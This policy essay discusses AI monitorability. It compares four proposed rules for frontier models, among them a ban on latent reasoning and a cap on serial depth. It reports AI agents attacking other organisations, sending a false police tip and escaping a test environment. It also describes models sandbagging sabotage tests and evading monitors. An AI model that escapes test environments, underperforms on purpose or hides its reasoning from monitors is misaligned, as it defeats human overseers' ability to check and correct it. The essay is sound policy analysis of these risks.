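*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. It begins with the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

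The hospital accident shows why a loss of scrutability could have this effect. Holding someone responsible usually means establishing what happened, why, and who could have prevented it. If the robot wrote that it was ignoring the sign, the hospital can ask the manufacturer why it sold a robot that does so. If the only record is a vector, the manufacturer can say that the robot must have missed the sign, and few outsiders could prove otherwise. Text has helped investigators of real incidents in this way. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Parv Mahajan, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, calls legible reasoning "extremely useful" to it.

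Societies already hold organizations to account without access to their members' thoughts. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for processes whose steps a responsible person can't follow in time. Schliesser describes how governments have used specialists, records and audits to manage such processes since the eighteenth century. The law can also assign liability without establishing a motive. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage a defective robot causes even if no one can explain the robot's decision.

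A recent lawsuit gives this reply some support. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court can examine what the company's managers knew and did without deciding what its AI agents intended.

However, the reply works better for deciding who pays for an accident than for finding out how to prevent the next one. Schliesser himself expects language models to replace steps that people could previously follow, including parts of the bureaucratic procedures that institutions use to manage opacity. If a hospital replaces the dispatcher who planned the deliveries with the robot's planner, it loses a person whom an inquiry could question. Liability also compensates victims after the damage, and may do little against a harm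 larger than the company could pay for.

### Four possible rules

The argument about Astra has led to several proposals for frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models. The proposals differ in when someone can check compliance and in what they would fail to detect.

| Rule | Earliest useful check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No latent reasoning | Before training | A model reasons more within its ordinary layers, or writes evasively |
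| A cap on serial depth | Before training | A model uses the permitted depth more effectively |
| Disclosure of measured monitorability | After training | A developer publishes poor results and carries on |
| Proof of safety by any means | After training, before use | A model hides its abilities during the test |

A ban is the simplest proposal to explain. *What is neuralese?* calls for regulation "with teeth" because it sees a small amount of looping as a step towards a model that reasons entirely in vectors. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI would like frontier developers to commit to never training a frontier-scale model that is recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable. Greenblatt said Astra's reported use of recurrent depth "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. He worried mainly that developers would scale it up, and he hoped OpenAI would go no further.

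People who want a line disagree about whether Astra has crossed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Korbak said that no frontier developer had yet trained the kind of model he feared. All language models compute in vectors between tokens, so a ban would have to define how much of this is too much. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI rejects the idea of a line. He expects any strategy that relies on legible chains of thought to fail eventually. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agreed that the method was always fragile but called it "insane" to give it up before something better exists. His remark supports keeping readable reasoning for now but doesn't commit him to any of the four rules.

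A cap on serial depth would supply the missing definition. It would treat loops and ordinary layers alike, which answers the objection in *The Specter Of Neuralese* that only the total depth matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on the depth. A limit of 20,000 operations, for example, would allow the 100-layer model described earlier, which has a depth of about 8,700, but exclude the looped version with 280 layers, which has a depth of about 24,000. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind isn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he fears a slide towards many loops, which such a limit could stop.

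A regulator would have to settle some details first. If users can change the number of loops, the limit has to cover the highest setting. The main definition used by Sheffield and colleagues also assigns a high depth to a model that stores long-term memories as vectors, even if it does no long reasoning in vectors at any one time. A robot that remembered yesterday's deliveries as vectors could therefore exceed the limit, while one that kept its notes in English might not. Sheffield and colleagues mention an alternative definition that would exempt very slow loops.

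The larger weakness is that depth measures only how much sequential work a model could do without writing. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to be a decent proxy for hidden reasoning ability, and they want companies to track it. But Astra can do far more without writing than its predecessors, even though Pachocki puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI believes that most of the decline in monitorability comes from greater intelligence. If so, a cap on depth would have done little to prevent that decline.

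Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, without requiring them to agree on a limit. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Third parties could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees could tell them if a company's statements were false. Companies could also publish monitorability scores, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* shows that such measurements are possible for an open model.

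The dispute over Astra is an argument for disclosure. Outsiders had to argue about the architecture from one anonymous report and a short statement by Pachocki. The policy writer Dean Ball compared this to people debating a company's finances online when no auditor has checked its accounts. Achiam objects that publishing technical methods helps competitors build more capable models. Reporting only a depth figure and test scores would reduce that risk, but a company with bad scores could still release its model.

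The remaining proposal sets a required result and lets the developer choose the method. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests that companies should use a model internally only if it can't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor may use any interpretability method that the company uses in practice. A company that believes probes or verbalizers can replace the chain of thought would have to show that they can. The rule would also cover a model whose written English had become uninformative, which a ban on latent reasoning would miss.

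But a model could pass by failing the sabotage tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. A developer that has already spent heavily on training a model will also be reluctant to shelve it because of a disputed test, whereas a limit on architecture applies before that money is spent. Greenblatt also finds it "spooky" to depend on AI systems to decode one another's hidden states. He doubts that strong interpretability tools will be ready within a year, but an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" predicts that such tools will match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within that time.

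Kokotajlo's position fits more than one of these rules. He thanked Pachocki for keeping Astra's depth low and urged him to help set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he said would take careful technical specifications and political will. A standard could combine a depth limit with tests of the finished model, since each would offset some of the other's weaknesses.

OpenAI's official statements come closest to the fourth rule. The system card commits the company to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, goes further and calls for safety standards that developers must meet to continue. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce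 them.

Whether companies would keep to such standards voluntarily depends on what IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. Let $c$ be this cost, $b$ the developer's own benefit from monitoring and $B$ the benefit to society as a whole. Binding rules are most useful when

$$b < c < B,$$

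because each developer would then save money by giving up readable reasoning, although society would lose more than the developer saved. If $c$ is smaller than $b$, developers have their own reasons to keep it. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* points out that nobody can know the size of the tax until a model without monitorable reasoning outperforms the best existing ones. It adds that governments may need an international agreement if they fear that regulation will drive research abroad.

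All four rules concern frontier models, so the hospital robot would probably be exempt. Its manufacturer could replace the written plan with a vector to make the robot faster, and the hospital might not learn of the change until it asked for the log.
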